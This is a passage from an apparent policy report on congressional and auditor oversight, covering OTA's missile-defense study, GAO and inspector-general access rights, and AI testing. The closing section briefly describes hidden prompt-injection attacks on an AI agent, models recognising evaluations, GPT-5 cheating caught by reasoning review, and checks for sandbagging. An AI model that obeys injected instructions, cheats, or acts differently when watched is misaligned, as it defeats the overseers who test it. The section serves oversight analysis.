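OTA worked through SDIO's arguments, including its claim that even a small defense could protect many military targets if it chose which ones to defend during the attack. In OTA's example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them to warheads at random, half the warheads get through. A target facing one warhead then survives half the time, and a target facing three survives one time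 in eight, so about 312 targets survive. If the defender first covers the 500 targets facing a single warhead, then uses its remaining interceptors to protect 166 of the others, at three interceptors each, it saves 666.

The method therefore more than doubles the number of survivors, but only if the defender can tell warheads from decoys and predict where each warhead will land. OTA reported that nobody had yet proved that SDIO's sensors could pick out the decoys. It also said the method suits missile silos better than cities, because a city has many targets and saving half of them would not save the city.

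OTA's conclusion about software was harsher. It wrote that there was a "significant probability" that the missile defense system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA counted a loss of at least 90 percent of performance as catastrophic, and used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously. Computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose targets with little or no human help. Other large software systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after years of use and correction, but a missile defense would probably be used in only one war. Simulations could help, but OTA did not see how anyone could collect real data on a mass missile launch to check them against.

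SDIO replied that its software problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely. OTA partly conceded the point, noting that nuclear deterrence already relied on missiles that neither side had used in war, and that a defense might discourage an attack even if the Soviet Union only suspected that it would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that OTA thought the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, which is stronger than what OTA wrote. The system was never built, so it is impossible to say whether OTA was right.

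OTA could also find out which studies SDIO had not done. It repeatedly asked SDIO and its contractors for an adequate analysis of space mines, which are satellites that follow another satellite and explode next to it, and concluded that nobody had done one. It also found no serious study of what would happen if both superpowers had similar defenses in space, a situation that might reward whichever struck first. Someone reading only public documents could not have told whether these studies were secret or did not exist.

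The report gave Congress five broad options. Congress could accept SDIO's plan to decide in the early 1990s, deploy sooner with whatever was available, or wait until research had shown that the later, more ambitious stages were feasible. It could also return to the modest research program from before SDI, with or without new work on defending American missile bases.

### What the Pentagon held back

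OTA gave Congress the classified report in August 1987, then spent months trying to agree with the Defense Department on a public version. OTA complained in the preface that the wheels of bureaucracy turned "very slowly—when they turned at all". SDIO, whose work OTA had criticized, stepped in to help in November, and the two staffs revised the whole report until both considered it unclassified.

The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with how an enemy might defeat the defense or destroy its satellites. OTA said these chapters contained no details that would help an adversary. It published their tables of contents and summarized their main conclusions in the opening chapter, without the supporting analysis. In OTA's view, the decision keeps nothing from the Soviet Union and "stifles rational public debate in the United States".

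The public therefore learned that nuclear weapons launched from the ground could probably cripple the first version of the system, but could not examine the reasoning. This mattered for Congress too, because legislators could consult the classified version but independent physicists could not check those chapters for mistakes or confirm them.

### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised smaller government. Congress then cut off OTA's funding. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, said that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but duplicated the work of other offices. He argued that CRS and GAO already had people who worked on science, and that Congress could get anything else it needed from the National Academies or private contractors.

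Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, that CRS was busy answering members' questions, and that both faced cuts of their own. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's analysts into CRS with a budget of $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm CRS, and the plan did not become law.

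Later events mostly support Inouye. According to one analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, Congress turned to the National Academies more often just after OTA closed, but soon did so no more than before. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. Congress may also not have missed OTA's reports very much.

Critics had a better case on speed. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, said OTA's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders answered that its staff also testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers while a study was under way. Congress had the classified version of the missile-defense report several years before SDIO wanted a decision, and the Pentagon's review caused much of the delay in publishing it. But the objection would be more serious for AI, because a model can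 fall behind the frontier in the one to two years a full OTA report took.

The charge of bias is harder to settle. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of echoing Senator Edward Kennedy, an influential member of its board. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Warner found at least nine public critics of SDI and only one clear supporter among the people OTA had invited to a 1984 workshop on arms control in space. But OTA's quality controls seemed to him as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said OTA had simply concluded that the SDI technology would not work as claimed.

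The criticism of the 1984 workshop and of Carter's paper has some merit. On a subject that divided the parties, OTA chose an author with links to a group that campaigned against SDI, and did not involve the board. The 1988 report is much harder to dismiss, because many people with a stake in SDI advised on it and SDIO itself reviewed the text.

OTA's design may have hurt it more than any single report did. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and Republicans had not controlled the House since 1955, so none of the new majority's House members had ever chaired a committee that OTA served. The CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet that favors reviving the office, quotes former Representative Robert Filner as saying that Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and that OTA had little political support. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA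 by funding it. Members have proposed this in nearly every Congress since 2001.

### GAO's technology team

GAO gradually took over part of OTA's work. Congress provided up to $500,000 for a trial study, which became a 2002 report on using biometric data, such as fingerprints, for border control. From then until April 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, about the number of full reports OTA published in a single year.

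In 2018 Congress commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent organization that advises on how government works. NAPA reported in 2019 that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. Hearings, which it considered a way for members to learn a subject, had fallen by 63 percent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Members' offices meanwhile spent more time answering messages from voters.

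NAPA concluded that better reports would not be enough if Congress had too few people able to use them. It recommended more technology assessment at GAO, more quick advice from CRS, and a new congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit experts. It did not evaluate whether to revive OTA, because Congress had declined to do so for more than two decades. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, told a hearing that the omission did not mean NAPA considered a revival a terrible idea.

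GAO had created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. The team started with 49 people and has grown to more than 100, according to Transformer. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

One reason is that the same people also audit federal science programs and help with GAO's other work. Several of the people NAPA consulted worried that technology assessments would get less attention when staff were busy. GAO as a whole also lost 126 employees between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CSRL. But the arrangement has one advantage over OTA, which had no auditing role, in that someone who has spent a year learning how a technology works can go on to audit an agency that buys it.

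### Fellowships and who pays for them

Congress has also borrowed technical people. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, run by a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, instead trains people who already work for Congress or the administration.

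These programs place experts in offices that could not otherwise afford them, and some fellows stay in government. But critics told Transformer that the programs too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow who drafts questions to put to an AI company's chief executive may depend on that company's investors for a stipend, or hope to work for the company later. Lupia and McCubbins's point about informants' incentives applies here too. Disclosing a program's donors would help with the concern about stipends but not with the concern about future jobs.

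Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for this when it could hire the people itself. Part of his answer is that voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. When fellows leave, they usually take much of what they learned about an agency with them, while a permanent office can ask the same agency about the same problem for ten years.

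### Parliamentary offices abroad

Several other countries kept offices similar to OTA. Germany's parliament has had its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990. An outside research institute runs it under contract, and the parliament's research committee decides what it studies. According to Transformer, the German parliament was one of the first to publish a study of generative AI, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. That is much faster than OTA's usual pace, and suggests that an office with permanent staff can study a new subject in less than two years.

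Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of a few pages that outside experts review before publication. A member can learn from one what a technology does and what scientists disagree about, but it is a poor substitute for a study like OTA's of SDI, which examined a government program's design for ways it might fail. Both European offices serve legislatures whose majority normally supports the government, so they may also have less reason than OTA did to seek conflict with a ministry.

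### Whether legislative staff make a difference

The missile-defense studies show that a technical office can find weaknesses in an agency's claims, but not whether doing so restrains the executive branch. The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower tried to measure such restraint more generally by looking at executive orders, which a president can issue without a vote in Congress.

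Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, start from the fact that most executive orders depend on powers that Congress has granted by law. A Congress that distrusts the president would like to write laws that leave him little room, but this takes people who can research a policy and draft detailed rules. Without them, a president facing a hostile Congress has both the motive and the freedom to act alone. The theory therefore predicts that divided government, in which the president's opponents control at least part of Congress, leads to more orders when Congress lacks these people and fewer when it has them, because detailed laws leave the president less room and the courts may overturn an order that goes too far.

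Bolton and Thrower tested this on presidential orders from 1905 to 2013, comparing the periods before and after the mid-1940s. In 1914 the committees of both chambers had just over 300 staff in total, and before a reform in 1946 Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. Committee staff later grew to more than 3,000. *How spending more money on Congress helps check the Presidents executive power*, Bolton and Thrower's summary of their results for the LSE, reports that under divided government presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year before 1945 and 10 percent fewer after it. The effect of divided government also varied with how much Congress spent on itself and how many committee staff it had.

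The earlier figure, and therefore the change of direction, rests on little evidence. By the usual count, the party opposing the president controlled one or both chambers in only three of the 20 Congresses between 1905 and 1945. One of the three came just after the First World War and another during the Depression, when presidents had unusual reasons to issue orders. The Second World War also changed the presidency and the agencies, not only Congress. Unless researchers sort the orders by importance, a minor personnel rule counts as much as a major change of policy.

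American states offer a better comparison because many legislatures with very different resources operate at the same time. Bolton and Thrower's later book, *Checks in the Balance*, examines thousands of governors' executive orders. According to the Hoover Institution, it finds that legislatures with few resources and weak powers struggle to check governors, who bypass them. Cook and Fortunato's police study suggests the same, though other differences between rich and poor legislatures may contribute to the results of both studies.

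All this research measures staff, money and formal powers in general. It does not separate engineers from lawyers or from aides who answer letters, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from technical knowledge. Bolton and Thrower's explanation depends mostly on people who can write tight laws. OTA, by contrast, needed people who knew enough to ask for a study of space mines before it could find that nobody at SDIO had done a proper one.

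## What auditors and inspectors general may demand to see, 1978 to 2026

Inspectors general and GAO have more detailed rights to information than OTA had, and Congress has strengthened those rights after agencies or courts narrowed them. But lawmakers designed most of these rights for the government's own records and spending, so they are poorly suited to a frontier model, which a private company builds and keeps on its own computers.

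### An inspector general's rights inside an agency

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 inspectors general (IGs). According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee wanted to remove the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programs they audit. The current version of the act, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives each IG timely access to all records "available to" the agency that relate to the programs the IG oversees.

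An IG's right of access covers only material "available to" the department. If the department runs a commercial AI model, its IG can read the contract, the department's own tests, any logs it keeps, and whatever the developer has handed over. The IG cannot use this right to get test results the developer kept internal, because the department does not have them.

An IG can also ask any other federal agency for information or help, so the IG of a department that uses a frontier model could ask CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, what it had found. CAISI would have to help only as far as was practicable and allowed by existing law. Since it tests models under voluntary agreements, it might be reluctant to share what developers told it in confidence.

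IGs choose their own staff, but ordinary civil service pay scales apply, and the act caps the daily rate for individual consultants. So IGs are at much the same disadvantage as Congress when hiring AI engineers. They can also hire outside firms to do studies if Congress provides the money, which is probably the quickest way for most of them to get a model tested.

The act is weakest when an agency refuses an IG access. An IG cannot subpoena a federal agency. The act requires the IG to report an unreasonable refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it. For especially serious problems, the IG can write a report that the agency head must send to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. Any further action is up to Congress.

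### The dispute over FBI records

The older wording, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* (2010), gave IGs access to "all records". From 2010 the FBI argued that this excluded records protected by other laws, such as wiretap, grand jury and some credit information. In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed. It concluded that the department could show its IG such material for some of the IG's work but not all of it, because "all records" was too general to override specific restrictions. The department's IG, Michael Horowitz, objected that the people under review would now decide what their reviewer could see.

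Congress answered with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. IGs now have access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions the IG and limits that access. The attorney general can still refuse grand jury material to IGs outside the Justice Department on several grounds, including serious harm to national security or to the country's trade or economic interests.

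The 2016 wording should help with AI, because a department could not use a general law on trade secrets to withhold a developer's documents from its own IG. The IG still could not publish what that law protects.

But a clearer right of access has not ended refusals. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a March 2026 letter to Congress from Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Cuffari wrote that the department had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases, and that this was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. Public Citizen is a determined critic of the Trump administration, but Trump appointed Cuffari in 2019, so he is not an obvious partisan opponent.

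An IG can also run out of time. The intelligence agencies' IG, Christopher Fox, has 14 days to decide whether a whistleblower's complaint is urgent and credible. In a January 2026 case, Fox asked one agency for its records, and one of his investigators asked that agency's own IG office whether it was looking into the matter. The office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review eight days earlier. Fox had to decide on the 14th day without being confident he had the evidence he needed. The law gives him direct access to information, people and facilities, and does not let agencies refuse merely because something is classified, but he considers such a law "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

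### When an agency head can stop an inquiry

Under the *IG Act*, as published by HUD OIG, the housing department's IG, an agency's head and deputy ordinarily may not prevent its IG from starting or finishing an audit or issuing a subpoena. The main exceptions cover the departments with the most secrets.

The Defense Department's IG works under the secretary's direction on audits that require information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary can forbid the audit, the subpoena or access to the information after deciding that national security requires it. The IG must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to explain the decision, according to the U.S. Code. The attorney general has similar authority under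 the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice*. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security can also take control of sensitive inquiries, under the provisions reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §412* and *Title 5, §417*.

A frontier model that helps the military choose targets or analyze intercepted messages would probably fall within these exceptions. If the defense secretary stopped an audit of it, Congress would learn of the decision but not what the audit would have found. A secretary who instead let officials answer slowly would not have to notify anyone.

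### GAO's right to records and *Walker v. Cheney*

GAO works for Congress, so no agency head can order it to stop. Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and finances, and lets it inspect their records. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sends a formal request, and the agency has 20 days to respond. If it still refuses, the comptroller general can report this to the president, the attorney general, the White House budget director and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can ask a federal court to order the agency to comply.

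The president can also block such a lawsuit. GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the budget director can block a suit by certifying that certain internal deliberations or law enforcement records are exempt from public disclosure and that releasing them would substantially impair the government's operations.

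GAO first sued over such a refusal in 2002. Two Democratic members of Congress had asked it to investigate a task force on energy policy led by Vice President Cheney, and GAO wanted to know whom the task force had met and what it had cost. Cheney refused. That December, Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that the comptroller general, David Walker, had suffered no personal injury that would let him sue. Any injury belonged to Congress, and neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena for the records or authorized the suit. GAO did not appeal.

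In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that GAO may sue for the records it needs and requiring courts to treat that permission as continuing. The law answers the judge's point about authorization, but perhaps not his constitutional objection. An agency deciding whether to hand over its evaluation of an AI model therefore knows that GAO can threaten to sue but might lose before a judge considers the request itself.

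### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO's access to intelligence has been in dispute for longer. It audited parts of the CIA from 1959 but stopped in the early 1960s because the agency would not let it see enough to audit it properly. In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress had meant its two intelligence committees to oversee intelligence activities, and that GAO had no separate right to examine them. GAO has never accepted this view.

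In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The resulting 2011 directive tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO and not to refuse a request merely because the information is classified. But it generally denies GAO access to what it calls core intelligence activities, which include collection operations, funding, and intelligence analysis and analytical techniques.

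An AI model that an intelligence agency uses to write or check its analysis seems very much like an analytical technique. GAO could probably examine how the agency bought its computers or trained its staff, but the agency would have good grounds for refusing to let GAO test the model. That leaves the intelligence committees, which have the legal right to know but very few people who could test the model.

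### Committee subpoenas to companies

A congressional committee can subpoena documents from a company, even one without a government contract, if the subject falls within the committee's assigned responsibilities and Congress could pass a law about it. AI easily meets the second condition. Committees also maintain that they can demand trade secrets, though they often negotiate over how to protect them. But the chamber's majority party usually controls subpoenas, so minority members can rarely compel a company to do anything.

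The Senate's investigation of the classified-advertising website Backpage was a fairly successful example. In October 2015 a subcommittee subpoenaed documents on how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused, citing the First Amendment. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The documents showed that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that the people advertised were children and published the edited advertisements.

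The Backpage case shows that a committee can get internal evidence that contradicts a company's public account. But even with a unanimous Senate, it took about ten months to win the court order, and a frontier model could be close to obsolete by then. Backpage's documents were also much easier to understand than a developer's test records would be.

### What the government can examine at a contractor

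GAO's right to examine a government contractor comes mostly from a clause in the contract. The law requires the clause in most defense contracts above a certain size, unless the government awarded them by sealed bid. GAO may examine records, including computer data, that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions under it, and may interview the company's employees about those transactions.

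The Supreme Court read an earlier version of this right narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). Merck had sold drugs to the government at fixed prices, and GAO wanted to see what it spent on research, marketing and administration. The Court held that GAO could examine the direct costs of making the drugs, but not the others unless Merck had allocated them to its government contracts. A frontier AI developer likewise trains a model for all its customers and then sells the government access to it, so its training records look much more like Merck's research records than Merck's manufacturing records.

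Commercial products are easier for the government to buy but harder for it to examine. The standard clause still lets GAO see records directly pertinent to a commercial purchase, but the company does not have to create records it would not normally keep. Agencies also usually cannot demand certified cost data for these products, so their own auditors have less to check. Federal purchasing rules have also long exempted most commercial subcontractors from GAO's clause. If a department gets a model through a cloud provider or a defense contractor, GAO may have a right to the seller's records but not to those of the company that trained the model.

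An IG has a stronger tool, the subpoena. The act lets IGs subpoena "data in any medium" and any "tangible thing" they need for their work, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. This power does not depend on a clause in the contract. An IG's jurisdiction can extend to contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service. A document published by the environmental whistleblower group PEER cites cases in which courts upheld IG subpoenas even when the IG was cooperating with prosecutors. The defense IG can also compel witnesses to testify, a power many IGs lack, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. Testimony could be as useful as the documents, because the engineer who ran a test may be the only person who remembers what went wrong.

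Congress can sometimes get the results of contract audits. IGs must list completed audits with questioned costs above $10 million or other findings they consider significant. The chair or senior minority member of certain committees can then demand a full, unredacted copy, which is due within 14 days. An IG could reasonably treat a false statement about a model's safety as significant, though the rule is mainly about money.

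### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of frontier AI for national security. The Pentagon described OpenAI's award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, and Anthropic described its own the same way. Congress created these agreements so that companies unaccustomed to government work could avoid most procurement rules. The usual audit clauses do not automatically apply to them.

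A separate provision covers prototype agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments. These must normally let GAO examine the records of everyone who takes part. But a company is exempt if it signed no other agreement in the previous year that gave the government audit access. If its only agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the kinds of records that those agreements already opened to the government. A senior contracting official can also waive GAO's access in the public interest after notifying Congress. GAO's right expires three years after the final payment.

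The four awards were far above the $5 million threshold. Google had sold to the government for years and could hardly have claimed the exemption for newcomers, but a younger company with few federal contracts might have qualified. The Pentagon announced the agreements without publishing them, so it was unclear from the announcements which companies had accepted GAO's clause.

The form of the agreement matters much less for the defense IG, because its subpoena power comes from the Inspector General Act rather than procurement law. The IG could demand a developer's records if they were necessary to review the Pentagon's program, but the defense secretary could stop the inquiry if it required access to operational plans or intelligence.

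### Do these rights reach the model itself?

None of these laws expressly gives GAO, an IG or a committee a right to a model's weights, training data or internal test results. GAO's contract clause almost certainly does not cover the weights or training data of a commercial model, and it covers test results only if they relate directly to what the government bought. A developer that trained a special version for the Pentagon and charged the Pentagon for the training would have a harder time refusing.

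As written, the subpoena powers of IGs and committees are broad enough to cover training data, internal test results and model weights, which are also data. But an IG would have to connect the demand to a review of the agency's program, and a company could argue that the demand was unnecessary, too burdensome or a danger to security. It is uncertain how a court would rule. Internal test results are the easiest case, because they resemble the safety records that companies already produce in investigations. Training data is harder, because there is so much of it and other people may own parts of it.

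The Commerce Department's IG may be able to get some of this information more easily from CAISI. The IG has a right to anything CAISI holds that is relevant to a review of CAISI's work, including its own results and any confidential documents developers supplied. The IG could therefore check whether CAISI's public statements matched its findings without subpoenaing the developer. This would not help with information CAISI never received.

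A right to data is also different from a right to run a model. An overseer might obtain the weights by subpoena, but the developer would not necessarily have to supply the software or computers needed to run them, or make a version that does not refuse requests. The overseer would probably do better to negotiate supervised access, using the subpoena as a threat.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

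The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, began stationing its own inspectors at the plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most sites have had at least two of these resident inspectors. The plant's owner must give them office space and let them move around the site much as its own employees do. Plant staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

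The inspectors watch tests and repairs, read the plant's internal reports of problems, and attend meetings. Unlike someone drafting a subpoena, they don't have to know in advance what to ask for. If a pump fails twice in a week, they can go and look at it.

New inspectors go through a qualification program that usually takes more than a year. They take courses on reactor technology, practice on control-room simulators, join experienced colleagues on inspections, and finish with an oral examination by a board. The NRC has generally limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect. Conflict-of-interest rules also restrict their investments and their dealings with the plant's owner. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects that the resident inspectors do not know well.

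The program has had serious failures. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The leak had gone on for years. The NRC's review mainly blamed the company but also found that the agency had missed signs its inspectors could have followed up.

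An AI developer would be harder to inspect this way because an inspector's knowledge of last year's model might be of little use. A reactor's design changes slowly, so seven years of experience at one plant remains useful. But an AI developer would also be easier to inspect because it has only a few important training runs and releases at a time, which perhaps a handful of inspectors could follow. The NRC can insist on access because nobody may run a reactor without its license. IGs and GAO have no comparable leverage over an AI company, which can usually decline a government contract whose terms it dislikes.

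### The dismissals of 2025

On the night of January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed inspectors general (IGs) across the government by email. Pasternak counts 17 dismissals that night and at least four more by March 2026, while the Congressional Research Service counts 18 early dismissals. The dismissed IGs included those of 11 of the 13 Cabinet departments examined in the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026).

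The two-sentence emails cited "changing priorities". When reporters asked President Trump about the dismissals, he said that some people thought some of the IGs were unfair or "not doing their job", and called it "a very standard thing to do". The one precedent was in 1981, when President Reagan removed all the IGs he inherited, though he later reappointed some. But Presidents Obama and Biden each removed only one, according to Pasternak. By 2025 the law also required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither.

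Two later cases looked more like retaliation. The IG of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), Paul Martin, warned on February 10, 2025, that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened controls over $8.2 billion in aid. Trump fired him the next day. In May the Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, told House committees that the department was unreasonably withholding documents and staff from her office, and Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. The timing does not prove Trump's motive, but other IGs almost certainly noticed it.

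Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. According to TribLive, government lawyers argued that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", and that the notice requirement did not limit this power because Congress had put it in a separate sentence. Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025) also records the government's argument that the president did not have to wait 30 days. Eric Soskin, a former transportation IG, sided with the president. In a brief for Soskin, the conservative legal group America First Legal argued that protecting IGs from removal would make executive officials less accountable.

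In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the firings had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate the IGs. She did not consider their loss of 30 days in office irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she reinstated them, Trump could notify Congress and remove them a month later. She also thought it a close question whether Congress could limit the president's power to remove IGs. She then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

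On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and it described removal at will as part of the president's executive power. The case was not about IGs, whom presidents could already remove without cause, but the government can now argue more confidently that even a 30-day wait interferes with that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by agency heads. That could affect the 35 IGs whom agency heads appoint. In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for a final round of arguments in the IGs' case.

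In practice, an IG can insist on seeing an agency's AI records but can then be fired, and a court may not reinstate the IG even if the firing was illegal. The office remains, but a successor may drop the inquiry.

### Smaller offices and fewer reports

By May 31, 2026, the average Cabinet-department IG office had over 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The Treasury's main IG office had lost 31 percent, the Education Department's 28 percent and the housing department's 25 percent. The administration had not expected losses of this size until late 2027. Congress had mostly kept the offices' funding steady, so congressional cuts cannot fully explain the losses.

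In the six months to March 2026, Cabinet-department IGs issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in a typical half-year from 2020 to 2024. Investigative reports fell most at the three offices that had lost the largest share of their staff, by more than half at each.

The Partnership, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, attributes much of this to the administration's treatment of IGs. That seems likely, but a government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year and probably delayed some reports. The comparison also counts a short report on one building the same as an audit of a whole department. The staff losses are better evidence of lasting damage, since offices cannot quickly replace experienced investigators.

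Two other changes affect the IGs' independence more than their capacity. Some IG offices now have political appointees in management positions below the IG, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked departure from past practice. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates the IGs, shutting the council down for more than a month. The website where most IGs publish their reports went offline, along with several that the public uses to report fraud.

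These conditions make it hard to take on a new technical subject. An office with a fifth fewer people must still do the reviews the law requires, so it will tend to drop optional work. A study of a department's AI model is optional unless Congress or the law demands it.

### More power for the intelligence agencies' inspector general

The proposal to strengthen Fox's office runs against this trend. In 2026 Representative Rick Crawford and Senator Chuck Grassley, both Republicans, introduced a bill to give the office the law enforcement powers that 25 other IGs have, including the power to make arrests and, with a court's approval, to search premises and seize evidence. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2026) reported that the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75 percent of the cases the office refers to it, partly because secrecy makes them hard to prepare.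 In July the committee included the change in its annual intelligence bill, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The same bill would increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier models.

Fox's examples support the case for faster investigations. His office waited 19 months before the Justice Department declined to prosecute an intelligence employee who had bought illegal gun parts from a Chinese company. The employee kept a security clearance throughout. In another case, it took more than three years to interview a former senior official suspected of improperly influencing contracts.

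For AI, these powers would be most useful where someone may have committed a crime, such as falsifying a model's test results to win a contract. They would help much less in an ordinary audit, because a search warrant requires probable cause, and an auditor who is only checking whether a model is reliable has none. Fox also asked for explicit power to inspect all of the agencies' systems, with no exception for "novel technologies". That would matter more for AI than the power to make arrests.

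## What AI testers found at each level of access, 2023 to 2026

Audit offices and inspectors general have little experience examining frontier models. AI testers have much more, although most have no legal powers and see only what a developer agrees to show them. Their results give a fair idea of what an overseer could learn at each level of access, and where it would still have to take the developer's word.

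### The public product

Anyone with an ordinary account can test how a released product behaves and how easy its safeguards are to get around, but the results depend heavily on the tester's skill. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later that year, published tests of an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent is a model that can use software and act for its user. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read, such as emails. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, but new attacks the testers wrote worked 81 percent of the time. An auditor who tried only the existing attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe.

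A customer testing a company's public product can't examine models the company keeps internal or see how it runs its own systems. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The same report disclosed that for about 11 months the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations.

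### Black-box access before release

Early access lets a tester investigate much the same questions while the company can still fix a problem or delay the release. In early 2023 OpenAI let a small group called ARC Evals test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The group later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. ARC Evals found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version that OpenAI released.

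Models can often detect when they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty for testers. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model's outputs identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought it would learn little about how the model behaved outside tests without a much longer study.

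Developers can make these tests more informative by letting testers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR still had to trust those answers, but a specific written answer is easier to check later than a general assurance.

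### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

If a fault appears independently in a share *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) runs. When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. A tester therefore needs about 300 runs to find a fault that appears once in 100 runs, and about 30,000 to find one that appears once in 10,000.

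The cost depends mostly on how long each run is. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was $25 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, a 2,000-token answer costs five cents, and 30,000 such answers cost $1,500. If the fault appears only during long tasks in which the model writes 200,000 tokens, each run costs $5 and the whole test costs $150,000, before counting the text the model has to read. Checking 30,000 answers at a minute each would take a person 500 hours, so in practice testers use another model to screen them, though it may miss some faults.

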